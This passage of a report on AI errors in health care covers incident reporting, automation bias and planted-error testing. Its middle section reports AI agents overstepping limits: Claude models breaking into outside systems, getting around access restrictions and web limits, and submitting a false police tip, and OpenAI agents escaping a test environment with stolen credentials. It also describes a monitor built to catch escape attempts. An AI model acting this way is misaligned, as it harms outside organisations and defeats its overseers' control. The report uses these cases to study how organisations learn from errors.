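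Patients did not clearly benefit. Morales and colleagues report no significant difference between the early sites and the others in serious events, which the VHA defines as those causing death or permanent harm. Less serious adverse events rose slightly at the early sites and fell at the others. Morales and colleagues think better reporting probably explains the rise. They may be right, but this measure cannot show that the program failed if a fall in recorded events would count as success and a rise counts as better reporting.

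The other 121 hospitals began the same program during the study, 54 in 2020 and 67 in 2021, so the later years of the study compared hospitals that had started early with hospitals that had started late. If the program works within a year or two, the late starters would have begun to catch up. The COVID-19 pandemic also arrived just after the early sites began.

Another VHA study, *Exploring the impact of high reliability organization implementation* (Morales, Hilton and colleagues, 2025), also found a difference in attitudes but not in injuries, this time among staff at 124 facilities. Facilities that started the program in 2019 scored 3.83 out of 5 on a staff survey about it, and those that started later scored 3.75, a small but statistically significant difference. Neither how long a facility had run the program nor its survey score was significantly related to how often staff hurt themselves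 lifting and moving patients.

The VHA results suggest that a program can make staff more willing to talk about errors. An organization that relies on people to catch AI mistakes needs staff to do this, but it also needs to know whether the program reduces the number of mistakes that reach patients. The VHA has not shown that its program does.

### Why reports can rise when safety improves

The number of incident reports depends on two things at once:

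$$\text{reports} = \text{incidents} \times \text{share that staff report}$$

Suppose a hypothetical ward has 200 medication errors a year and its nurses report 10% of them, or 20. A safety program then cuts errors to 150 and raises the reporting rate to 20%. The ward now files 30 reports, 50% more than before, even though it makes 25% fewer errors. If a program instead frightened staff out of reporting, reports would fall while errors rose, and the program would look successful on paper.

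Staff at acute hospitals in England sent about 67,000 incident reports to the national system in its first three years, 2003 to 2005, and almost 1.1 million in 2013 alone. The number rose because more people had started using the system, not because care had become many times more dangerous. *Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety?* (Howell, Burns and colleagues, 2015) found no relationship between a hospital's reporting rate and its death rate (a correlation of −0.01). Reporting rates were somewhat higher where staff said their hospital encouraged reporting and somewhat lower where they said the hospital punished people. Howell and colleagues advised against judging a hospital's safety by its reporting rate, though the national regulator was already doing so.

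Hospitals also miss much of the harm that occurs. The inspector general of the US health department independently identified harm to Medicare patients, then asked the hospitals whether they had recorded it. The resulting 2025 report, *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, found that they had missed about half. Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems* adds that in 46% of the missed cases, staff had not considered the event to be harm. According to TechTarget, the inspector general found in 2012 that hospitals missed 86%. A hospital that improved its recording that much would report far more harm even if its care stayed the same.

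The reporting problem may also affect a study that seems to support the practices. Vogus and Iacobucci (2016), in *Creating Highly Reliable Health Care*, surveyed 1,685 nurses in 95 hospital units about management practices intended to help staff notice and handle the unexpected. Units that used more of these practices had fewer medication errors and falls. Respect among colleagues and "mindful organizing", the everyday habits of looking for trouble that Weick and Sutcliffe describe, accounted for part of the link. This account of how the practices might work is more specific than those in the other studies.

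Vogus and Iacobucci also found more errors and falls in units where nurses did more than their jobs required. Perhaps badly run units depend on such nurses. Or, if the error counts came from staff reports, conscientious nurses may have reported more of what went wrong. A survey at one point in time cannot separate these explanations. It also cannot show whether good practices reduced errors or calmer units found the practices easier to keep up.

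Counting only serious events avoids some of these difficulties, since a death or a permanent injury is harder to overlook, but someone still has to decide which events count. Poppy, Ziniel and Hyman (2022), in *Variability in Serious Safety Event Classification among Children’s Hospitals*, sent seven deliberately difficult cases to hospitals in the children's network. In one, a pump with a history of faults failed while giving a heart patient epinephrine. The patient's blood pressure dropped, but he or she later recovered fully. Among the 65 hospitals that agreed this was a departure from accepted practice, 37 called it a serious safety event and 27 did not. A hospital could therefore lower its rate by becoming stricter about what qualifies.

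Serious events are also rare. At the starting rate in the children's hospitals, a hospital with 300 beds, 80% of them full, would expect

$$300 \times 0.8 \times 365 \times \frac{0.77}{10{,}000} \approx 6.7$$

serious events a year. The network's 32% improvement would reduce that to about 4.6, a difference that one hospital could easily see by chance. By the standard formula for comparing two rates, a study would need about 19 such hospitals in each group for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. To detect a 10% improvement it would need about 220 in each group, and more if the hospitals differed much from one another. With only 18 early sites, the VHA comparison could easily have missed a modest benefit.

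### What a convincing trial would look like

Evaluations need comparison hospitals because otherwise a program can get credit for improvements that happened everywhere. An English program, the Safer Patients Initiative, did not use the high-reliability name but had a similar mix of leadership, culture and infection control. The Health Foundation's *Safer Patients Initiative* (2011) describes an evaluation of nine hospitals in the program and nine matched controls. Staff became much better at recording patients' vital signs, by about the same amount in both groups. Only one part of the staff survey changed significantly, and it favored the controls.

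Chen, Hemming and colleagues (2015), in *Secular trends and evaluation of complex interventions*, call this a "rising tide" and warn against the opposite mistake of concluding from the lack of a difference that the changes were useless. The control hospitals were under the same public pressure and may have been making similar changes. Random assignment does not remove this problem. In a randomized trial they describe, of emergency teams for patients whose condition was getting worse, cardiac arrests, unexpected deaths and unplanned intensive care admissions together fell by 0.39 per 1,000 admissions in hospitals with the teams and by 1.41 in hospitals without them. The difference could have been chance, and some of the country's other hospitals were adopting such teams at the time.

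Ehret, Hemway and colleagues (2025), in *An Interdisciplinary Approach to Reducing Serious Safety Events*, report that serious event rates had risen at children's hospitals across the United States over the previous two years. They attribute the rise mainly to a surge of sick children in late 2022 and early 2023, which worsened staff turnover. A hospital that adopted a good program just before the surge could have ended up with more harm than it started with.

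A convincing trial would randomly choose which hospitals start first and leave a long enough gap before the others begin. The VHA came close when it divided its hospitals into three waves, but it did not randomize the comparison. Randomized trials of safety programs are feasible on a smaller scale. *Can patient involvement improve patient safety?* describes a trial that assigned 33 British hospital wards either to collect patients' safety concerns and act on them or to carry on as before. Every ward stayed in the trial, but the program had no significant effect.

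Outside reviewers should measure harm by reading a random sample of patient records, without knowing which hospitals had started the program. The Safer Patients evaluation did this for the quality of nurses' observations. Reviewers would also find many lesser injuries, so the trial would not depend on rare disasters. Comparing their findings with each hospital's own incident reports would show separately whether harm had fallen and whether staff were reporting more of it.

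The trial would also have to separate the high-reliability practices from the other changes that usually come with them. For example, every hospital could receive the same infection-prevention bundles, while only half received the training in reporting and speaking up. If harm fell further in the hospitals with the training, the bundles could not explain the difference.

The VHA can no longer easily run such a trial of its main program. According to *Frontline Supervisor Perspectives on Enabling High Reliability and Fostering a Just Culture*, the program now operates in 170 medical centers, so there are few if any hospitals where it could be delayed. A health system that has yet to train its staff to catch AI errors could still introduce that training to its hospitals in random order.

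## Reporting and learning from AI errors and near misses

To learn from a small AI error, an organization needs someone to notice it, recognize that the AI played a part, and report it. The organization then has to investigate, warn others who use the same system, and change something. Preoccupation with failure works only if every step succeeds, because nobody can investigate an error that went unnoticed, and the danger remains if nobody acts on the lesson.

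### From a thousand errors to twenty reports

Suppose a hospital uses an AI system 100,000 times a year and the system makes an error in 1% of uses. Staff notice 20% of the errors and report 10% of those they notice. (All these figures are made up.) The number of reports is

$$100{,}000 \times 0.01 \times 0.20 \times 0.10 = 20.$$

The hospital has had 1,000 errors, but a safety manager who receives twenty reports in a year might reasonably think the system works well. Encouraging staff to report more could reveal at most the 200 errors they noticed, and the hospital would still not know about the other 800. Staff at the veterans' hospitals seem to have become more willing to talk about errors, but this doesn't help with errors that staff never see, and AI errors are easy to miss.

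The twenty reports would also be a distorted sample. Suppose 900 of the errors are obvious, such as a note that describes the wrong patient, and staff notice 22% of them. The other 100 are subtle, such as a slightly wrong dose, and staff notice 2%. Staff still notice 200 errors, but only two are subtle. If they report one in ten, the hospital can expect about 20 reports of obvious errors a year and one report of a subtle error every five years. If the subtle errors are the dangerous ones, the hospital will spend its effort on the less dangerous errors.

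Someone who notices an error may not know that AI produced it. Suppose an ambient scribe, which is software that listens to an appointment and drafts the clinical note, writes 50 milligrams where the doctor said 15, and the doctor signs the note. The pharmacist who later questions the dose sees a mistake under the doctor's name and may well report it as a charting error.

ECRI, a nonprofit that investigates problems with medical technology, surveyed 124 people about AI errors, mostly leaders in quality, safety, risk or compliance. In the past year, 31% had encountered an AI output they believed was incorrect or misleading, 34% had not, and 35% were unsure. Nine percent said an AI error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care. The survey is too small to show how common such errors are, and safety leaders probably see less of the daily work than nurses do. But the uncertainty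 is still a concern, because hospitals would rely on people like these to run a reporting system for AI.

Staff who recognize an AI error may still not report it. *Learning from safety incidents in high-reliability organizations* (Serou, Sahota and colleagues, 2021) describes three obstacles to reporting in health care, all unrelated to AI: staff are unsure which incidents to report, do not know how reports will be analyzed, and fear punishment. AI probably adds to the fear. When a colleague catches an AI error late, someone has already approved the output, so reporting the error also exposes that person's failure to notice it.

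Deciding which AI errors to report is also harder. A doctor who corrects a wrong dose in a drafted note has caught a near miss, but reporting every such correction would cause the overload that Chassin and Loeb warned about. A hospital could have software count the routine corrections and ask staff to report only errors that could have done serious harm or that they cannot explain. The count would be rough, since doctors also edit notes for style, but a sudden rise would be worth investigating.

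### What a clean record can rule out

A hospital that does not trust its reports can check a sample of outputs itself. Suppose reviewers check $n$ cases and find no errors. If the true error rate is $p$ and the cases are independent, the chance of that result is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest error rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean result:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

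If reviewers check a random sample of cases and find no errors, the upper 95% confidence limit on the error rate is about three divided by the number of cases. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 1,000 cases without an error, the limit is about 0.3%. A system with that error rate would make about 3,000 errors in a million uses, but it would still pass a check of 1,000 cases about one time in twenty. To lower the limit to one error in 10,000 uses, reviewers would have to check about 30,000 cases and find no errors.

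The rule holds only if the reviewers chose the cases at random and would have caught every error. If they catch only half, the limit doubles to 0.6%. The system must also have stayed the same, so the count should start again when the vendor installs an update. A hospital that checks 1,000 cases a month and receives a new version every month cannot get the limit below 0.3% for the version it is using, unless it has good reason to think the versions make the same mistakes.

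An absence of reports is much weaker evidence than an absence of errors in checked cases. In the made-up hospital, staff report only 2% of errors. A thousand uses without a report are therefore consistent with an error rate as high as

$$\frac{3}{1{,}000 \times 0.02} = 15\%.$$

Hospitals can partly make up for the rarity of reports by pooling them. If one hospital receives a report of a subtle error about once every five years, fifty similar hospitals using the same model could expect ten such reports a year. Someone who saw all ten might notice that they described the same mistake.

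### Where hospitals can send reports

ECRI has pooled reports of problems with medical devices and other technology since 1972. In August 2026, it extended its reporting network to AI (Taylor, 2026, *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors*). Hospitals and clinicians can now report suspected AI errors, malfunctions and near misses. Reporting is free and confidential. ECRI's clinical and engineering experts investigate and share their findings with the person who filed the report. If they find a safety risk, ECRI sends a hazard report with recommendations to manufacturers, health care providers and regulators.

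This design handles several of the later steps well. People have more reason to file a second report if they learn what came of the first, and a hazard report can warn a hospital before it has the same problem. But ECRI depends on someone noticing the error and suspecting the AI. ECRI says that no central body in health care tracks how often AI tools give wrong or misleading outputs, or how often those outputs reach patients. Its network will collect examples of such errors, but it cannot measure their rate because it counts reports but not uses of each system. Measuring the rate would take something more like the random checks described above.

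The Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a group that develops practices for using AI in medicine, had already asked hospitals to report AI problems. Their *Guidance on the Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare*, which CHAI (2025) announced on September 17, 2025, includes "voluntary, blinded reporting" as one of its seven elements. A hospital would record AI errors and near misses in its existing incident system, then send the details, without identifying the patient or the hospital, to an independent organization that can look for patterns and share lessons. For AI tools regulated as medical devices, it would also use the US Food and Drug Administration's reporting channels.

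The guidance gives three examples of what to report: unsafe recommendations, biased outputs, and a large drop in performance after an update. The last two are unlike most hospital incidents because they may be impossible to see in any one case. A nurse can report that a model missed one patient's infection, but usually cannot tell that it has begun to miss twice as many, because that requires comparing many cases. Regular tests can catch errors that staff would never notice on their own, and the guidance tells hospitals to run them. It also tells hospitals to agree with vendors on who does the monitoring and to set up a way for each side to tell the other about updates and problems.

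The Joint Commission and CHAI prefer voluntary reporting because they fear that new rules would burden hospitals and slow innovation. Confidentiality also gives a hospital less reason to hide a mistake. But hospitals with weak monitoring may file no reports at all, so the pooled reports will contain the least information about the hospitals where AI is most likely to be doing unnoticed harm. A hospital can also remove too much detail from a report to keep it confidential, because other hospitals need to know the product, the version and the kind of case to tell whether they have the same problem. If a vendor has only a few customers, though, those details may reveal which hospital sent the report.

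Blame is a problem inside hospitals too. ECRI's *AI use in diagnostic care*, which announces its ten leading patient-safety concerns for 2026, ranks the use of AI in diagnosis first, "Lack of Recognition and Reporting of Harm Events" fifth, and a culture of blame eighth. ECRI's chief medical officer, Dheerendra Kommala, warned in 24x7's *AI in Diagnosis, Rural Care Gaps, Preventable Diseases* that people can overlook early signs of risk when clinicians do not feel safe reporting concerns. According to Healthcare Innovation's *AI for Diagnostics Tops ECRI's Patient Safety Challenge List*, ECRI advises health systems to treat staff fairly, encourage them to speak up about AI problems, and investigate what they report. This is sensible, but the veterans' hospitals followed similar advice without a clear benefit to patients.

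Lessons do not spread easily either. Hughes (2026) complains in *Patient safety is the missing piece in the AI conversation* that people in British health care too often solve the same AI problems separately. Hughes's charity, Patient Safety Learning, has set up networks where companies that build AI and health service staff who buy it can discuss risks. About 70 people came to its first workshops in London in October 2026. These discussions can explain a problem in more depth than a reporting form, but they reach only those who take part.

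Investigators also need to start soon after an incident. Serou and colleagues reviewed 25 articles on how organizations in aviation, the military and other hazardous fields learn from incidents. The methods included structured discussions (debriefings), in which everyone involved has an equal chance to speak, and simulations, in which staff re-enact the event. After an airliner crashed in Canada with ice and snow on its wings, a simulation helped flight crews see the importance of fatigue, stress and proper maintenance. These methods helped people learn if they took place soon after the incident and had a capable leader. The studies were too different to combine into one estimate, so Serou and colleagues could not determine how much the methods help or which is best.

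By the time anyone investigates an AI error, the vendor may have replaced the model, and many models can give different answers to the same question. A hospital should therefore save the input, the output and the version number when the error occurs. Otherwise its staff may be unable to reproduce the error and may wrongly conclude that it was a one-off.

### How Anthropic found its models' errors

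AI developers have an advantage in learning from errors because they can keep transcripts of what their models did and search them months later, whereas a nurse's unnoticed slip seldom leaves such a complete record. In 2026 the AI developer Anthropic published several accounts of such searches, which show that even a complete record helps only if someone looks in the right part of it.

On July 30 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real outside systems during tests of their hacking ability. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company found these cases by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. The scan missed a set of transcripts from tests that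 also had internet access. Staff discovered the gap in August while gathering transcripts for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The missing set contained a fourth break-in, from January, which had gone unnoticed for about seven months and might have gone unnoticed longer if nobody had been preparing material for outsiders.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Software flagged 9.2 million of them, about 2%, for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. This is much better evidence than the first scan, and preoccupation with failure requires looking again after a miss. But four known cases are a small test. By the same 5% standard as the rule of three, finding all four is consistent with a search that misses about half of such cases. The reviewer was also a Claude model,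 so it may have shared some blind spots with the models it was checking.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published a month later on October 9, describes four kinds of less serious cases. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around a restriction to reach data behind a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on its web access. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and wrote that the cases had "minimal real-world impact."

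Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that on July 18 Anthropic had a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, invent example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. One page belonged to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, and the model submitted a form there as if it might have information about a case. CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic warned the police on October 7, 81 days later. The police then found the tip in the site's records, marked as spam. It had not been forwarded to them.

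The false tip was a near miss, and only Anthropic could recognize it as one. The police had not seen the tip, and a detective who read it would have had no obvious way to know that an AI system wrote it. The spam label, which Anthropic did not control, prevented any harm. As with Sagan's near misses, one can read the result as good luck or as a working safeguard. The police still took the tip seriously because false information could mislead investigators and hurt grieving families. Anthropic is probably right that the impact was small, but an organization that judges errors only by their impact will learn less from those that other people happened to catch.

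The disclosure also leaves out some of what other developers would want to know. Anthropic did not name most of the organizations involved and withheld some details, partly because the organizations asked it to and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Hospitals face a similar choice when they remove details from a report to protect patients. Other developers can still learn from the account that a model with live web access may submit a real form while carrying out a made-up task.

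*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic responded by cutting live web access for its internal evaluations. Fortune adds that the company is changing its training to make such behavior less likely. Cutting access is the more dependable measure for these tests, because a model that cannot reach a police website cannot send it a false tip, even if no one is watching. But it also makes the tests less like the conditions in which customers use the model, so they may reveal less about how it behaves there.

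Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes an automatic monitor that the company also built after the July incidents to recognize trouble as it happens. The monitor is a classifier, a program that sorts actions into categories, and it looks for a model trying to escape its test environment or gaining internet access unexpectedly. When it flags an attempt, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. It could well have stopped the break-ins, but it might not have stopped the false tip, because web access was an expected part of that task. Since a safeguard designed around the last incident can miss the next one in this way, less serious cases are worth collecting even when they did no harm. The same account reports that models had made use of several other configuration mistakes without compromising any outside system, and each of those was a chance to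 fix a weakness before it caused a break-in.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Staff also have to feel safe telling outsiders what went wrong, and a dispute at OpenAI has raised doubts about whether they do. In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into servers at Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August.

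OpenAI then fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) reported the firings on October 2, and ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives both sides. OpenAI said on October 9 that an investigation had found the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust and denied that the firings were about safety concerns or speaking out. It did not publicly identify the information involved.

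The researchers dispute this. Korbak said he was told he was dismissed for how he had communicated with METR, and answered that talking to METR was his job. In their letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the researchers wrote that Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable, and had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. Balesni believes the company fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. All three feared that OpenAI's internal and external statements about the dismissals had discouraged staff from disagreeing openly about safety.

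The public evidence does not settle who is right. A company can have good reasons to punish careless sharing, since details of a break-in may help someone repeat it, but it could also use a confidentiality rule to get rid of people whose findings are embarrassing. To tell which happened here, an outsider would need to know what the researchers shared, whether the rule clearly forbade it beforehand, and whether OpenAI had punished other people who did the same thing. An independent reviewer could examine this without publishing the sensitive material.

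The effect on reporting may not depend on who is right. OpenAI's remaining staff will decide what to tell an evaluator partly by guessing why their colleagues were fired. If the rule was clear and they know what it says, they can keep talking to METR within its limits. If they do not know, their safest choice is to say less, and METR could not easily tell what they had left out. Sailors on an aircraft carrier, by contrast, know in advance that the Navy wants them to report a lost tool. A developer that invites an outside investigation could give its staff similar assurance by agreeing in writing, before the work starts, what they may share with the investigators and whom to ask when they are unsure.

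## Keeping human reviewers alert when the AI is usually right

Staff can report only the errors they notice, and they tend to notice a smaller share of them as an AI system improves, because checking seldom turns up an error and they have other work to do. Suppose a pharmacist takes two minutes to check each dose that an AI system suggests, and catches every mistake. The pharmacist will find a mistake about every 40 minutes if 5% of the doses are wrong, but only about once in every 33 hours of checking if 0.1% are wrong.

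Many people respond by checking less. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, interviewed 12 regular users of AI. One described examining a system's work at first and later handing it over: "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." This is sensible up to a point, since a better system needs less checking, but attention can fall faster than the error rate does:

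$$\text{errors that get through} = \text{outputs} \times \text{error rate} \times \text{share missed}$$

Suppose a system produces 10,000 outputs, 2% of them are wrong, and reviewers miss 20% of the errors. Forty errors get through. An update then halves the error rate, but the reviewers trust the new version more and miss half of its errors. Now 50 get through, so the finished work is worse than it was before the update.

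Reviewers can let an error through in two ways. Suppose again that the ambient scribe writes 50 milligrams instead of 15. A doctor who signs the note without reading the dose, because the notes are usually right, shows automation complacency. A doctor who reads the dose, sees 15 milligrams in the patient's chart and still signs, assuming the software is right, shows automation bias. More time to read might help the first doctor, but probably not the second, who has already seen the correct dose. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that the two problems overlap and affect both experts and beginners. It also concludes that simple practice does not overcome complacency and that training and instructions do not prevent automation bias, so a memo telling staff to stay vigilant will probably achieve little.

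### Rare errors and competing work

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) first measured the effects of complacency in a flight simulator, in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*. Forty people steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored for malfunctions, and they also had to notice any that it missed. For some participants, the routine detected a constant share of malfunctions, either high or low. For others, the share switched between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant routine were substantially worse at noticing missed malfunctions than people whose routine varied.

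When monitoring was their only task, however, participants noticed failures very efficiently, no matter how reliable the routine was. Complacency therefore depended on competing work as well as trust. A doctor who reads AI-drafted notes between appointments is in much the same position as the participants who also had to fly the plane.

Rare targets are easier to miss, even when people have nothing else to do. In a 2005 experiment described by the Association for Psychological Science, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search mock X-ray images of baggage for target objects. When the targets were less frequent, people spent less time searching and were more likely to miss them. Some misses in such experiments are hasty key presses that people correct if they can change their last answer.

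People are most likely to miss the rarest targets. *The ultra-rare-item effect* (2014) used data from a baggage-screening game with 78 kinds of illegal item and found that detection fell steadily with the logarithm of a target's frequency. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

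This is a problem for people who review AI output, because AI errors come in many kinds. If 1% of a system's outputs contain an error, and the errors are spread evenly over 20 kinds, each kind appears in only 0.05% of outputs. A reviewer may keep catching wrong doses but miss the one note in 2,000 that leaves out an allergy.

Dissanayake and colleagues followed their interviews with an experiment on errors that trigger no warning. They gave 36 programmers six tasks each and a coding agent to do the work. In two of the six tasks, the agent's code contained a defect but passed the automatic checks. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functions. The programmers fixed 28 of the 71 defects, or 39%. After 34 of the 43 misses, they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

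Programmers who were more skilled in the programming language fixed more of the hidden defects. Beginners fixed 17% and advanced programmers fixed 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. More experience with coding agents did not help. The tasks also differed in difficulty, with programmers fixing 8% of the defects in one and 75% in another. A reviewer's overall catch rate can therefore hide a kind of error that almost all reviewers miss.

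Doctors did no better on a more ordinary task. The PCMed Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal Messages?* describes a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues, in which 20 primary care doctors edited 18 AI-drafted replies to patients, four of which contained errors. According to Epocrates, between 13 and 15 of the doctors failed to correct each error properly. These counts don't distinguish doctors who overlooked an error from those who saw it and trusted the draft, and a hospital would need to know which happened before choosing a remedy.

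### Following advice that is wrong

The most striking evidence of automation bias comes from a study of mammogram readings. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with ratings that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten ratings were all correct, to build trust, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning. Twelve of the remaining 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

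Some of that difference comes from the help the radiologists got from correct suggestions, rather than from harm. To isolate the harm, a study needs to measure how people perform without AI.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial held in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. The 44 doctors in the trial had each completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations if they wished. For half the doctors, the recommendations contained deliberate errors in three of the six cases. These doctors scored 14 percentage points lower than those given unaltered recommendations, after statistical adjustment (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7).

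That average covers all six cases, so if the errors had no effect on the three unaltered cases, the difference on the other three was about 28 points. The trial is good evidence that training does not fully protect doctors from bad advice. It cannot show that they would have done better without AI, because every doctor had access to it. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, an overview of AI in medical education, describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals that included a no-AI baseline. Wrong AI recommendations reduced their accuracy to significantly below that baseline.

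Some studies have found much less deference. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the share of tumor cells in tissue images, then saw an AI estimate. They abandoned a correct judgment for the AI's wrong one in 38 of 560 assessments, about 7%. The 560 include assessments where the AI was right, so the rate when it was wrong was higher than 7%.

*Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* found the opposite of automation bias. When the first reading of a mammogram was wrong, second readers had about twice the odds of reaching the right decision if that reading came from AI rather than from a person. But this AI was less accurate overall than a human first reader because it raised more false alarms. Those false alarms may have kept the second readers skeptical, so the benefit might disappear with a more accurate system.

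The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that the size and persistence of automation bias vary with the task, the interface and who is accountable. The experimental figures are also hard to apply to practice because the advice was wrong so often, in half the cases in the Pakistani trial and in 30% of the later mammograms in Dratsch's study. If rare errors are harder to catch, people who review a system that errs once in a thousand uses could do worse than these doctors. On the other hand, doctors in practice can examine the patient and have more to lose from a mistake.

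### Planting known errors

Real threats are rare in airport baggage, so airports use software called threat image projection to insert stored X-ray images of guns, knives and bombs into the images of passengers' bags. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, explain that this makes screeners see threats more often, gives them feedback they would otherwise almost never get, and measures how well they do. At the European airport they studied, screeners caught 88% of the planted threats. At many airports, EU rules require screeners who fall below a minimum standard to retrain and pass a test before they return to work.

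A hospital could do the same with AI output by changing a dose in some drafted notes, or moving an outline on some scans, and recording which ones it had changed. Suppose it plants 200 errors and reviewers miss 30. The miss rate and its 95% margin of error are

$$\frac{30}{200} = 15\%, \qquad 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.15 \times 0.85}{200}} \approx 5 \text{ percentage points.}$$

The reviewers probably miss between 10% and 20% of errors like the planted ones. A log of caught errors doesn't include this miss rate. Suppose the same reviewers catch 40 real errors a month, and real errors are as easy to catch as planted ones. At a 15% miss rate, the AI made about $40/0.85 \approx 47$ errors and seven got through. About four would get through at a 10% miss rate, and ten at 20%.

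The result is much less useful for judging individuals. If 20 reviewers share the 200 planted errors, each sees only ten. A reviewer who misses 15% of errors in the long run has about an 18% chance of missing at least three of the ten. If the hospital retrained everyone who missed at least three, it would probably retrain three or four people who were no worse than their colleagues.

The larger difficulty is making the planted errors realistic. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 professional screeners to rate 600 images with planted threats. About a third looked wrong, including 65% of the images of loose items in trays but only 8% of the images of bags. Some threats passed through other objects or floated at odd angles, and others were in places where no attacker would hide them, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. Screeners who learn to spot these flaws will score well without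 getting better at finding weapons.

AI errors may be harder to imitate than guns. Changing a number in a note is easy, but the errors that matter most may be ones nobody has thought of. If real errors are subtler than planted ones and reviewers miss half of them, then for the 40 they catch each month, they miss another 40, rather than the seven estimated from the planted errors.

In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through several AI systems. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30. Together, the systems caught 93. The seven they all missed were places where Litvak had deleted information from the paper. A weakness of the experiment is that Litvak did not know how the planted errors compared with those in real papers.

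A set of planted errors should therefore include missing information as well as wrong information. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a study of AI systems that check clinical notes, reports that the doctors in Biro's simulation caught about a quarter to a third of each kind. The most realistic examples come from an organization's own collection of past errors and near misses, which is another reason to gather them, though that collection leaves out the kinds of error that staff have never noticed.

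It is also uncertain whether planted errors help people catch real ones. Riz à Porta and colleagues expect the feedback to help but did not test this. Dissanayake and colleagues offer a hint from their programmers, who also had tasks in which the agent's code visibly failed the checks. The programmers caught 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The numbers are small, and overall the programmers did no better after a visible failure than before one. But if alertness fades this quickly, a hospital would have to plant errors often to maintain it.

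The effects of feedback may last longer. After the first three tasks, the programmers saw how their solutions had done, and their success with hidden defects then rose from 28% to 51%. The study had no comparison group without feedback, so part of the gain could have come from practice.

If reviewers spend five minutes correcting each of the 170 planted errors they catch, the total is only about 14 hours. Writing believable errors takes longer, and someone with clinical knowledge has to do it. The hospital must also make sure that no planted error reaches a patient. Unlike a picture of a gun, a wrong dose in a live record is dangerous until someone removes it. It would be safer to plant errors in copies of old cases, or to have software restore the correct version before anyone else can open the note.

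Planted errors can also damage trust. Staff may resent being tricked, and people who fear for their jobs after missing a planted error are unlikely to report missing a real one. The hospital can reduce this risk by telling staff in advance that it plants errors and by using the results mainly to find weak points in the review process. Reviewers may also dismiss a strange output as probably a test. They need to treat every error as real until the software identifies it as planted, which it should do as soon as they respond.

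### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

Organizations can also have reviewers reach their own judgment before they see the AI's. Someone who has already written down a diagnosis has something to compare the AI's answer with, and also stays in practice. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a paper on AI systems that look for security flaws, cites earlier research in which this approach reduced over-reliance.

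A randomized trial with 70 US doctors found no overall advantage in having them diagnose written cases before seeing an AI's analysis rather than after (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*). Doctors who judged first scored 82% and those who saw the AI first scored 85%, a difference that could easily be chance. Doctors without AI scored 75%. However, those who saw the AI first did significantly better than those who judged first, by 8.9 points, on the final diagnosis and next steps, the decisions that matter most to a patient.

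This result is weak evidence on whether judging first protects doctors from bad advice. The AI alone scored about 90%, so doctors who relied on it were usually relying on a good answer. A trial of that protection would have to give both groups wrong advice in some cases. Doctors who judged first might do better on those cases and slightly worse on the rest. If so, the choice of whether to have doctors judge first would depend on how often the AI is wrong and how much harm its errors do.

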